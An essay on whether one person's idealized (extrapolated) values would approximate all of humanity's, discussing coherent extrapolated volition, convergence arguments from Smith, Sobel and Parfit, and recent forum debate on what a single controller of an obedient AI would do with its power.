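# Whether one person's idealized values would approximate all of humanity's

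## What it would mean for one person's values to stand in for everyone's

A person's idealized values are what that person would want if fully informed, clear-thinking and given ample time to reflect. Philosophers have used the notion for more than a century to explain what makes something good for someone. People's present wants are a poor guide because they can rest on mistakes, and a corrected set might do better. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the notion because someone would have to decide what a future AI capable of reshaping the world should aim at. Aiming it at what people want today would build today's mistakes into everything that followed.

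Suppose one person, the controller, has decisive power over a very capable and obedient AI. The controller asks the AI to work out what they would want after learning everything relevant and thinking for as long as necessary, and then to bring that about. Nobody else has a say. The other eight billion people might get roughly the world they would have chosen on reflection. Or the controller's temperament, religion, ideology or cruelty might survive this reflection and shape the world everyone else lives in.

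### Extrapolating one person

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied most of the vocabulary for this problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred chose A only to get the diamond.

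Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find lemonade but no orange juice, and you bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. You have used a model of your friend's mind, with better information added, to work out what your friend would choose.

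Yudkowsky's version extrapolates a person in three directions, toward having better information, considering more arguments, and knowing and controlling themselves better. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes out of what feels like goodness might stop on seeing a printout of their own emotions that shows a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. A person's extrapolated volition is where they would end up after going far enough in all three directions, starting from their current mind.

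The starting point matters a great deal because, for Yudkowsky, no outside standard of wisdom guides the extrapolation. It has to begin with the person's own idea of what counts as thinking better, then let the improved person revise that idea in turn. He also expected untidy results. An extrapolation has "spread" when it could come out several ways, and "muddle" when it contradicts itself, as with someone who wants a banana only while they don't have one. Its "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today, who would find it incomprehensible at long distance.

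Another story about Fred shows how much extrapolation depends on the person's own wishes. Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, and rationalizes the decision by saying that he must stop Steve from hurting people. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, since a less hateful Fred would look back on it in horror. This argument relies on Fred already disapproving of his hatred. If he were proud of it, the extrapolation would have much less basis for excluding the murder.

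The idea has precedents in philosophy. Arbital lists John Rawls and Nelson Goodman's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together, and the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which are based on what a better-informed version of you would recommend. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the general view "idealizing subjectivism". It has been something like his best guess about ethics, but he doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard, because choosing how to idealize someone already requires values, and different reasonable choices may give different answers. He also worries that the view makes people too passive, so that they wait to discover what they would value instead of deciding it.

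### Combining many people

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what each of us would want if we had more knowledge and quicker minds, "were more the people we wished we were", and had done more of our growing up together. The AI then acts where the results agree.

"Coherent" means that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree enough. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example in which nearly everyone, on reflection, might want not to be turned into paperclips, while no amount of reflection would bring them to agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it. In Yudkowsky's 2004 sketch, a strong, clear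 preference held by 10% of humanity can counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and blocking an outcome takes less agreement than steering towards one. If people's extrapolated wishes agree on nothing, then there is nothing that humanity wants in the relevant sense, and the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

CEV filters out one person's odd tastes because others don't share them, but nothing filters out a single controller's, so the AI acts even on the controller's taste in pizza toppings. CEV also extrapolates people as if they had grown up together. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making your decisions alone in a padded cell, partly because he thought that social life pushes people towards being nicer. A single controller could ask for an extrapolation that includes other people's company and criticism, but doesn't have to.

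Forum writers often blur the two ideas by speaking of one person's CEV, as Oliver Habryka does in the title of his April 2026 essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. "Extrapolated volition" is the better term for one person's idealized values.

Neither definition assumes that people's idealized values agree, so the claim that one person's would match everyone's needs a separate argument. When a reader asked Yudkowsky what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV, he acknowledged that his own extrapolated volition might differ from humanity's. Arbital calls it unlikely that every human carries the same implicit moral questions. The 2004 paper describes a nightmare version in which only a fifth of humanity cares about niceness and the rest vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. Yudkowsky thought this "a real possibility" under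 his own proposal.

Later writers have avoided this exercise. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should be aligned to, objects that CEV can't start until the entire extrapolation problem is solved. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

### Three meanings of "close enough"

People who ask whether one person's idealized values would approximate everyone's may be asking any of three things: whether two people's idealized values have the same content, whether one person's ideal world would be good according to the other's idealized values, or only whether that world would be better than a specific alternative, such as human extinction or rule by an AI that shares no one's values.

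The answers can differ, as in this invented example. Ana has finished reflecting and rates possible futures on a scale where her own ideal world scores 100 and a lifeless universe scores 0. Ben, Carla and Dmitri have also finished reflecting. Ben wants quiet, stable communities with little novelty. Carla wants a long, luxurious life for herself and a few friends, and would leave the rest of the universe idle. Dmitri wants his followers to flourish and everyone who ever opposed him to suffer forever.

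| Whose ideal world | Ana's rating | Same values as Ana? | Good by Ana's lights? | Better than extinction (0)? | Better than an AI that keeps a small human reserve (5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's | 80 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla's | 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Dmitri's | −30 | No | No | No | No |

Disagreement between Ben and Ana doesn't show that Ben would make a bad controller. Showing that Carla's world is better than extinction doesn't establish much either, since it is still worse than a world where an AI leaves humans a small place to live. Ben might also find Ana's restless world unbearable even if she finds his acceptable.

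One person's values can stand in for another's only if the two agree about which worlds are better. Selfish values don't meet this condition, however alike the people who hold them are. Two people who each want above all to rule the world could be described as having values with the "same content", but they rank the possible worlds in nearly opposite ways.

### What a controller would want and what a controller would do

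An obedient AI follows its controller's instructions. It works out what the controller would want after ideal reflection only if the controller asks it to, and the result takes effect only if the controller doesn't overrule it. A person's idealized values can therefore be very different from what that person would do with power.

In the comments under *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Zach Stein-Perlman was more worried that Putin would not reflect well than that his reflected values would be bad. He argued that people dislike changing their minds and that a ruler might not listen to an AI whose advice sounded weird or implied that the ruler was a bad person. Habryka replied that Putin clearly understands how useful intelligence and information are, and that over centuries he would have to make an effort to stay the same. Another commenter answered that a person can become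 much smarter and better informed without ever examining his values, and might prefer to lock them in.

That last answer seems right, though incomplete. Intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a ruler has reason to want more of it, but questioning the goal gets him nothing he now wants. Habryka granted that most worlds in which such a man ends up in charge would go worse than he supposes in his essay, and said his argument did not cover them.

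Even a controller who sincerely asks for reflection may object to the result. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a machine to extrapolate their values, then look at the output and are horrified that the future contains no glorious deaths in battle. At that point they could still overrule the machine.

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a May 2026 reply to Habryka, gives the example of a dictator who gains the power to edit his own mind and promptly hardcodes his ideology into it. A commenter objected that this describes an unenhanced human who has gained power, and that someone properly extrapolated would think of better ways to protect what he cares about. The objection is a reasonable one against this example. How rulers have used power is direct evidence of how the next one would use it, but it is weaker evidence of what any of them would want after ideal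 reflection, because none of them went through it.

### Wants that rest on mistakes

Some changes under reflection are easy to predict. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* distinguishes terminal values, which are things a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental values, which are things a person wants for what they bring. In his example, a man wants to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia, but only because he wants her to live.

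A standard formula for decisions makes the difference exact. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of how much the person values the outcome times how likely the action is to produce it:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Suppose the sister's survival is worth 1 and her death 0. If the man thinks she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, giving it scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. If he believed the reverse, the scores would swap and he would fight to keep the drug away from her. His terminal value, the U in the formula, would stay the same. New facts change P, which instrumental values depend on.

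Wants that rest on factual error should change under extrapolation. Two people who argue over banning guns because they disagree about how a ban affects crime would stop arguing once they knew the effect. Yudkowsky doubts that arguments over female circumcision are like this, because he does not think they are really about how best to reach a shared goal of treating women fairly.

Sorting a real person's wants into the two kinds is hard because both kinds feel alike. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" both seem like things we should simply do, so the strength of a person's feeling is a poor sign of which kind a want is. Hatred is the most important case for a controller. A dictator may persecute a minority because he believes that it secretly causes his country's troubles, and a sound understanding of economics would remove that reason. But as a commenter under *Many individual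 CEVs are probably quite bad* pointed out, he might keep the hatred anyway because he enjoys feeling superior.

So knowledge alone should resolve some disagreements but not others. More argument and self-knowledge might reduce the rest, since they can change what a person wants for its own sake, as they did with Fred. There are three positions on how much disagreement would remain.

The near-coincidence claim is that most people's idealized values have almost the same content, because most of their current disagreement comes from error and circumstance. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider a similar possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They note that if people under good conditions came to see what is truly valuable and were moved to pursue it, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly great future.

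The acceptability claim, which Habryka's essay defends, is that people's idealized values may well differ, but almost anyone's would produce a world most others would judge good.

The third position is that people who start with different values and dispositions end up with different idealized values, some of which other people would find terrible. On this view, even one person might end up with different idealized values depending on the order in which they encountered the facts and arguments.

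## The case that idealized values nearly coincide

People could reach nearly the same values after reflection for either of two reasons. Human beings might be so alike underneath that correcting each person's mistakes would leave everyone wanting the same things. Or some things might really be worth wanting, and anyone who reasoned well enough would come to want them, much as anyone who adds correctly gets the same total. If either is true, it hardly matters who controls the AI. A controller's cruelty would result from some mistake, and an AI that helped him reason better would lead him to give it up.

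### One design for every human

Yudkowsky set out the biological argument in a 2008 essay, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. It concerns complex adaptations, traits such as wings that need many genes working together. Evolution assembles these one gene at a time, and a gene that helps only in combination with another gives little advantage until the other is common. Suppose a trait needs six genes and each is independently present in 10% of the population. Only one individual in a million would be expected to have all six, so carrying any one of them almost never helps and none spreads. If each gene were present in 99% of the population, about 94% of individuals would have all six.

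Yudkowsky concludes that any very complex biological machinery must be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. One bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He thinks the same is true of brains, so Einstein's brain had very nearly the same design as a village idiot's.

The argument comes from evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, point out that each parent passes on a random half of their genes. Both sexes carry nearly all the genetic instructions for both male and female organs, and a genetic switch on the Y chromosome determines which set the body uses. If only women carried the genes for female organs and only men carried the genes for male ones, their children would inherit a useless jumble of both. The same reshuffling would break up any alternative human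 psychology that depended on hundreds of genes found only in some people.

People differ genetically, but Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of this variation to parasites, which adapt to one host's body chemistry and then have to adapt again to the next host's. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The different materials stop termites from spreading from the wooden house to the others, without changing the layout.

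Everyone has roughly the same psychological mechanisms for anger, fear, joy and attachment. That rules out a hidden minority with an entirely alien psychology, and it gives some reason to expect that people who reflect will care about many of the same things.

### From shared machinery to shared values

They may still care about those things to different degrees. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a mechanism for aggression that everyone has but that some people's genes set off more easily, giving them a "shorter fuse". Two people who differ in this way have all the same parts, but one may want to punish an insult that the other would forget. As with Fred's hatred, extrapolation has a clear basis for removing the short temper only if the person already regrets it. Much of what people disagree about is also a matter of degree. Nearly everyone values loyalty and fairness, but people disagree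 about how much of one to give up for the other.

A psychological mechanism that all people share can still produce differences between them, because it responds to their circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides expect people to become aggressive where others prey on the passive, and to become peaceful where others punish aggression. They think a lasting situation can permanently change a person's thresholds for these responses. An AI that extrapolated such a person's values from their current mind would start from the changed thresholds.

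How alike humans seem also depends on what you compare them with. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Z. M. Davis guessed that it was leading up to a more or less objective morality for humans. He objected that people may be nearly identical by the standards of all possible minds and still vary enormously by human standards. The human standard is the relevant one here, because a controller chooses among futures that people care about. Those who hate his choice would take little comfort from knowing that a random alien would have chosen something stranger.

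Yudkowsky apparently replied that the essay was not groundwork for that conclusion. His 2004 paper on CEV and his later account on Arbital both leave room for deep moral differences between people, so whatever he now thinks of the genetics, he doesn't treat a shared brain design as proof of shared idealized values.

### Differences that selection preserves

In his essay, Yudkowsky allows one exception to psychological unity, the difference between men and women, which persists because neither sex can drive the other to extinction. Commenters replied that other differences can persist for a similar reason. Under frequency-dependent selection, a trait is more advantageous the rarer it is, so it neither dies out nor spreads to everyone.

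The biologist John Maynard Smith's game of hawks and doves is the standard illustration. Two animals meet over food worth V. Hawks fight until one of them is hurt, at a cost of C, and doves back down. Two hawks can each expect (V − C)/2, a hawk takes everything from a dove, and two doves get V/2 each on average. If p is the share of hawks in the population, the two types do equally well when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

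which gives p = V/C. If the food is worth 2 and an injury costs 10, the population settles at one hawk in five. When there are fewer hawks than that, being a hawk pays better, and when there are more, being a dove does.

The psychologist Linda Mealey applied this reasoning to people in 1995. She proposed that a small number of people in every society are born with little capacity for guilt, shame or sympathy, and that their numbers stay low because cheating works best when most people are trusting. She distinguished these "primary" sociopaths from people who turn to cheating because of the circumstances they grew up in.

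Tooby and Cosmides doubt that the hawk and dove game explains much about human personality. The mathematics is the same whether one person in five is always a hawk or everyone is a hawk a fifth of the time. They argue that a person who can judge the situation and act accordingly will usually do better than one whose strategy was genetically fixed at conception. But they don't rule out genetically fixed strategies. A single gene can act as a switch, and many genes can each turn an existing mechanism up or down a little, without sexual reproduction breaking the mechanism. The kind of sociopathy Mealey describes would need nothing more, because feeling less guilt takes no new machinery.

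Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) draws on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending to argue against the idea that human psychology has hardly changed since people left their ancestral environment. Cochran and Harpending accept that humans have had too little time to evolve new complex adaptations, but stress that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects. When the question is whose values a controller would hold, differences between neighbours matter more than differences between populations. Tooby and Cosmides cite figures that put about 85% of human genetic variation within groups.

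Whether Mealey was right about why sociopaths exist also matters little here. Even if harmful mutations produce them, they lack something that, according to the argument from human nature, everyone has. A claim about most people's idealized values can be true despite a few exceptions, although the exceptions would matter a great deal if one of them became the controller. Ordinary variation in temper, sympathy and appetite for risk is a bigger problem for the near-coincidence claim because it affects everybody, and twin studies link a good part of it to genes.

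### Smith's claim that rational people want the same things

People who start with different values could still end up with the same ones if good reasoning led everyone to them. The philosopher Michael Smith defended this idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and revisited it in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). The moral problem of the title, as Hubin (1999) describes it in *Converging on values*, is that moral statements seem objective and also seem to motivate the people who accept them, but motivation depends on desires, which are subjective.

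Smith's solution was that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational, and that all fully rational agents would want the same things. To be fully rational, Smith says, you must have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberate correctly, which includes vividly imagining your options, and be free of depression or anything else that distorts what you want. Your desires must also form a coherent whole. The claim that such agents would all want the same things is interesting because Smith doesn't list kindness or fairness among these conditions, so a cruel person could apparently meet them all.

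Smith argued that a change in someone's beliefs about what is desirable should change what they want. Someone who believes cruelty is not worth wanting but still wants it is in an incoherent state of mind. So if arguments gradually brought everyone to the same beliefs about what is desirable, their terminal values (Smith calls them intrinsic desires) should converge too. Smith thought history gave some grounds for optimism, because moral argument tends to produce agreement and people have settled disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's. He thought the best explanation was that they were discovering moral truths that can be known by reasoning but are far from obvious.

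This is a much bolder claim than Yudkowsky's. Smith wanted agreement among all possible rational beings, because agreement among the people who happen to exist might be an accident. Even if everyone alive wanted only pleasure, a different population could have wanted something else.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, begins by asking what it would mean for desires to converge. Smith counted two people as wanting the same thing if each wants the larger slice of cake for himself. By that standard, perfectly rational people who each wanted only their own pleasure would have converged. But they could not stand in for one another, just as two people who each want to rule the world could not.

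Tastes are a difficulty, since no amount of reflection will bring everyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith answers that rational people could still agree on what to do given each set of tastes. He prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, the good wine bar down the road would give him a reason to go there. Sobel thinks this is a clever way to deal with ice cream, but it works only for preferences that people are willing to treat as tastes. He borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard's opposition to cruelty is an ideal rather than a taste, because he wants not to be cruel even if he should someday want to be.

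So everyone would have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes, and also on the ideals. Some of these ideals are personal and have little to do with morality, such as some people's desire to dress fashionably even when they don't feel like it. A controller might likewise think he should want an austere and warlike life for himself, and perhaps for others, whatever their inclinations. None of Smith's conditions obviously shows that the controller is mistaken.

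Sobel is also unconvinced by Smith's appeal to history. People have often reached moral consensus through bad arguments, or by talking mainly to those who already shared their vocabulary and upbringing, or because those who disagreed were in no position to object. Smith needed cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Smith had also endorsed Derek Parfit's 1984 remark that non-religious ethics is at a very early stage and that we can't yet predict whether everyone will reach agreement, as in mathematics. Sobel points out that this undercuts the appeal to history, because if most earlier consensus relied on religious authority, it is little evidence of what well-informed people would conclude without that authority.

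If Sobel is right, someone who reflects perfectly and ends up alone in their views may have made no mistake. Philosophers sometimes imagine an ideally coherent Caligula, a ruler who wants other people to suffer and is perfectly consistent in wanting it.

### Whether the ideal conditions assume the conclusion

You could guarantee convergence by calling people rational only if they reach the approved answer. Smith tried to avoid this, and he now thinks his defence of convergence failed because he couldn't. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds what he regards as good grounds for rejecting them. One ends up a utilitarian, and the other believes that morality rests on principles people could justify to one another. To say which of them reasoned badly, Smith would need to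 know which premises deserve belief, which he had hoped to learn from where good reasoners end up.

Smith has since replaced the argument with a narrower one. He says an agent can be a better or worse example of its kind, as a parasite can. A good agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, both in its actual situation and in others it might have been in. Other people can prevent an agent from doing this, as can its own earlier choices. Agents therefore do it most reliably in a world where everyone wants everyone to be able to pursue their aims, and wants not to interfere with anyone else's pursuit of theirs. Smith concludes that every ideal agent has these two desires. He now accepts that, beyond these, people may want whatever they happen to want.

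If this argument works, it would exclude a tyrant, which matters. But a controller with a very capable AI is already about as safe from interference as an agent could be, and he doesn't need anyone's goodwill to get his way. Smith could answer that a good agent is reliable even in worlds where he has no such power, but it isn't clear why someone who has it should care. Smith's ideal agents also want to help partly because he counts that desire as part of being ideal. An AI that gave its controller more facts and time to think would have no reason to add the desire if he lacked it.

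In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood and carefully reflected on the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. He believed that there are moral truths that people can recognize by thinking about them, and lasting disagreement under ideal conditions would have cast doubt on that belief.

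Most of his conditions look harmless, but the one about "distorting influences" is a problem. Fatigue and bribery clearly count, but it is less clear whether a strong sense of honour or a lack of sympathy does. If something counts as a distortion because it leads people to the wrong answer, the claim is true by definition and does not predict where a real person would end up. It becomes a prediction, and might be true, if we list the distortions before looking at the answers. Nobody has met the conditions, and professional philosophers, who probably come closer than most people, still disagree.

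Parfit's claim is also about beliefs. A controller could agree with everyone else about what is good and still prefer something else.

### Soares and the Romans

In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed that extrapolating only his own values would give the same or nearly the same result as extrapolating all of humanity's, because his idealized self would choose to consult everyone else. He was arguing that if a few AI developers ever have decisive power, they should use it to prevent catastrophe and then hand the long-term future to some process that allows for moral growth, without leaving their own mark on it.

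Delegation is probably the most plausible way for one person's idealized values to match everyone's. Soares would only have to want other people to have a say, not share their tastes or ideals. But delegation works only if the controller would want that after reflection, and one commenter doubted that Soares could know this about himself. The commenter argued that if you can already describe what you would want when wiser, you are probably describing what you want now. That seems a little strong, since people can often predict some of their own changes of mind, but Soares's list of what his idealized self cares about (fairness, human potential, moral progress) does read like a list of his present values.

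Soares also asked readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. Most people today would call that a disaster. Some readers asked whether it would also have been a disaster to lock in what the Romans would have wanted on reflection. One thought it would have been fine. He argued that Roman values weren't stable under reflection, and that locking them in would have been like a five-year-old making a binding choice of career. He didn't expect extrapolated Roman values to differ much from those of a broader group.

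Another reader objected that the changes in values since Roman times don't show what a Roman would have concluded by thinking. If one country conquers another, the grandchildren of the defeated may hold the conqueror's values, but that doesn't show what their grandparents would have come to value on reflection. He expected people from different periods and cultures to reach quite different values, unless the designers of the extrapolation had quietly arranged for it to return those of 21st-century Western liberals.

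The objection is right about history, but it doesn't show that the Romans would have kept their values after idealization. A hypothetical senator who owns slaves and loves the arena may believe that slaves are naturally suited to slavery, and better information would remove that belief. His pleasure in watching men die doesn't depend on a similar mistake, because he already knows that they die. Getting to know the gladiators might spoil that pleasure, or he might admire them more and enjoy the games as much as ever.

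A third reader suggested that both sides could be right, depending on what the AI extrapolates. If it extrapolates only the mental design that all humans share, it should get the same answer from a Roman, a modern president or anyone else. If it extrapolates everything in a particular person's mind, the answers will probably differ. This explains much of the appeal of the argument from human nature, but also why the argument doesn't help much with a controller. An obedient AI that extrapolates its controller starts with everything in that person's mind. If it ignored what distinguishes him from other people, the result might well be good for humanity, but it would no longer be a guide to what he would want.

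### What present agreement shows

People already agree on a good deal, and moral views have changed in ways that most of us think are improvements. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider both facts weak evidence that people would converge on the right values. Yet a surprising number of people who read their drafts were hopeful even about a dictator.

Much of today's agreement is about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure malaria. But they would disagree if they had vastly more power. The first might turn people into blissful beings with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a terrible loss.

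Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church defended polygamy on religious grounds until the United States government put heavy pressure on it to stop. In 1890 the church's president had a revelation that the practice should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Nobody could put that sort of pressure on a controller.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that people agree partly because they have reflected so little. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. The comparison holds only if reflection tends to wander. Walkers heading for the same mountain may get closer together as they go. Smith and Parfit disagree with their critics about whether ethical reflection has a shared destination of this kind, and the analogy can't settle that dispute.

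Moral progress is also hard to use as evidence, because we judge moral change by the values it gave us, so it would look like progress wherever it had led. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that liberal values might owe their success to who won particular wars, or to the needs of industrial economies. They add that many past reforms happened because the victims protested and organized. Chickens can't protest or organize, and neither could a digital mind designed to enjoy its servitude.

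Very capable AI could correct people's factual errors, show them where their reasoning contradicts itself, and let each person explore what they would think after millions of years of reflection from many different starting points. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to help, but they still argue against expecting most people to converge. Two people who make no factual or logical errors can still disagree because they began with different values or trust different ways of reflecting.

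They also distinguish wanting to do a particular thing you believe is best from wanting to do whatever turns out to be best. Someone with the second kind of motivation will change course when a good argument shows they were wrong. A controller may have only the first kind. He might want to glorify his nation, believe this is the best thing he could do, and still want it after his AI had convinced him that it wasn't.

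## The case that values differ but almost anyone's would lead to a good world

Even if a controller still wants to glorify his nation after his AI has convinced him that something else would be better, he might run a world that most people would be glad to live in. Oliver Habryka, who runs the team behind the online forum LessWrong, argued along these lines in April 2026 in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He wrote the essay quickly and hoped someone would later make the case better.

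Habryka guesses that the vast majority of people, including those we call evil, would want a universe full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognizably human ways. These beings might be the person's descendants or copies, or strange new minds. He doesn't think that all minds converge as they grow wiser. He expects most animals and most AI systems to end up with values very far from ours, and he allows that humans may diverge radically from one another too. But he denies that being a dictator, a ruthless executive or a swindler makes someone's values worse to extrapolate than those of a random non-human mammal, or of a current language model left to itself.

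Habryka makes these comparisons because some people, fearing an AI that serves Xi Jinping's values, want America to build powerful AI before China does, even if hurrying makes it more likely that nobody controls the result. He would much rather see his own values extrapolated than Xi's, but he thinks almost any human winner is far better than none. He still doesn't want to reward whoever races fastest. He suggests it might be right to commit in advance to destroying the prize rather than let it go to someone who made disaster more likely by racing for it.

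### Why a ruler might be less cruel than he looks

Habryka discounts rulers' reputations because people tend to believe that rival countries' leaders are evil and their own are decent. He also thinks people wrongly assume that someone evil in one way must be evil in every way. Rising to the top of an autocracy probably favours ruthlessness, but he argues that it favours competence far more. In the comments, he guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, if such a scale makes sense.

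A rough calculation makes that guess seem less strange. Picking one person out of Russia's roughly 144 million takes about 27 bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking someone from the worst tenth takes only 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), which leaves nearly 24 bits for competence, ambition, luck and everything else. The calculation assumes that cruelty and competence are independent, which one commenter disputed. The commenter argued that reaching the top of such a regime takes skill at stopping rivals from uniting, and that Stalin did this through his paranoia, so without it he might not have been competent in the relevant way.

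Dictators also do much of what they do to stay in power, an argument Habryka bases on *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about political survival. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off, crush rivals and suppress everyone else, whatever he would prefer. An AI that made him completely safe would remove those reasons. He would probably still enjoy being adored, but he could have that without making his admirers suffer.

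Safety would also remove some of the controller's reasons for kindness. A dictator today needs most of his subjects fed and able to work, because his power depends on what they do. Another commenter pointed out that a controller whose AI does all the work has no such need and might give people nothing. Cruelty and kindness that were only a means to an end would both disappear, and how people were treated would depend on what the controller cares about when nobody can help or threaten him.

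Habryka expects what remains to be mostly good. Powerful people spend most of their days on mundane concerns. They have friends, people they love, and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's, and the patriots among them want their countries to prosper.

None of this shows that they care about strangers, but they might not have to care very much. In *Alignment to Evil* (2026), a forum discussion about authoritarians gaining control of AI, one participant argued that even a slight interest in other people's well-being could produce an enormous amount of it, because the controller only has to tell the AI to provide it. If he devotes 1% of his resources to other people's flourishing, they get about 1% of the best possible outcome, which is a great deal on the scale of the universe. He can also let people have whatever doesn't conflict with his own wishes. For example, a ruler who wants to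 be worshipped can let his worshippers spend the rest of their time as they like, if he doesn't mind how they spend it.

Someone replied that a slight interest in suffering would have just as large an effect. A person can also be very kind to those he counts as his own and enjoy the pain of everyone else, so the balance of kindness and cruelty in his character may matter less than whom he counts as his own. The first participant hoped that a ruler with aeons to learn would gradually include more people. A third thought the ruler could just as easily come to include fewer, as he grew callous from treating people like dolls. No human has ever had power that complete and secure, so we can't learn much from history about which is more likely.

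### Whether cruelty would grow with the universe

Suppose the controller hates a man called Bob and wants to torture him forever. Habryka grants that this would be very bad, but he thinks the good in the rest of the universe could outweigh it. Even a controller with thousands of enemies could keep them on the old Earth. The harm would outweigh the good elsewhere only if the controller created vast numbers of new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob. Habryka thinks the controller would need a very odd combination of views about decision theory and other people's values to do this, and that anyone fanatical enough to hold them would probably be too damaged to win and keep power.

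That last step is weak. *David Althaus's Shortform* includes Germany under Hitler and the Soviet Union under Stalin among its examples of worrying fanatical ideologies. And as a commenter under Habryka's essay observed, a fanatic only has to control himself until he has won.

The same commenter thought Habryka made hatred sound too much like a theory. Someone obsessed with Bob may find that no amount of pain is enough. Once Bob can't suffer any more, the only thing left that feels like hurting him more is to make another Bob. Habryka replied that this looked like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse on reflection. The commenter agreed that some people would be glad to get rid of the urge, but said others would see that giving it up means less pain for Bob, and would arrange their reflection so that they never give it up. In Gibbard's terms, their hatred is an ideal and not a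 taste, because they want to go on hating Bob even if they could stop.

A controller might also cause suffering as a by-product, as farmers do now when they raise animals for meat. Habryka doubts that this would last, because the ideal cow for making meat is a mass of fat and muscle cells growing by itself, or something more like a factory. He thinks suffering probably exists because it served a purpose in evolution, and that an AI designing a mind from scratch for some other purpose would have no reason to include it. If suffering were useful, even a minuscule amount of concern would lead the controller to work around it. Similarly, if a controller wanted crowds of admirers or armies to defeat, Habryka thinks minds built purely for those roles would probably lack most of the machinery for suffering.

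One commenter asked why this argument doesn't apply to happiness as well. If a controller who wants slaves would get ones who feel little, because he cares only about what they do for him, then a controller who wants cheerful subjects might get ones who smile but feel little. Habryka's argument works only if most people want others' happiness to be deeply felt and hardly anyone wants their suffering to be.

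In an earlier note on what would happen if one person became "God-emperor", the AI alignment writer tsvibt suggests why people might be lopsided in this way. Nearly everyone, tsvibt argues, has a deep wish to understand and be understood, and to do with someone else what they could not do alone. Only a real peer with some authority over their own future can satisfy that wish, so anyone who has it has at least a weak reason not to enslave everybody. Another conjecture in the note is that love grows with knowledge more than hatred does. You can easily hate someone you know almost nothing about, but it may be hard to go on hating them as you learn more. An exception is a torturer who wants to do the worst thing possible to someone, and so has to know them very well. And tsvibt is unsure whether an immortal Genghis Khan, a thousand years after conquering everything, would still want only stunted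 minds around him.

If this is right, it partly answers the objection about hollow subjects. But a few dozen good friends might satisfy the wish.

### Selfish and indifferent controllers

In Habryka's picture, even a ruler who enjoys terrorizing people does it in a small region around himself while a vast civilization flourishes elsewhere. A commenter asked why a selfish ruler would bother to create that civilization. He might store nearly all the resources he can reach to prolong his own life, and keep only a small court that lives and dies at his whim. There would then be about as much terror as flourishing. Carla's world in the earlier example is similar, except that she was nice to her friends.

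Habryka answered that the vast majority of people want children and want their children to have children, and that this alone would fill the cosmos in time. That depends on how many children they want. If every couple has two, no generation is larger than the one before, but if every couple has three, each generation is one and a half times as large, and the eighteenth is about a thousand times the size of the first. Rich people could already afford far more children than they have, so most people seem to want some descendants rather than as many as possible. But the controller wouldn't have to want a huge population himself. If he gave his descendants enough freedom and resources, those who wanted large families would eventually account for most of the growth. They wouldn't have the resources if he saved every star for his own future use.

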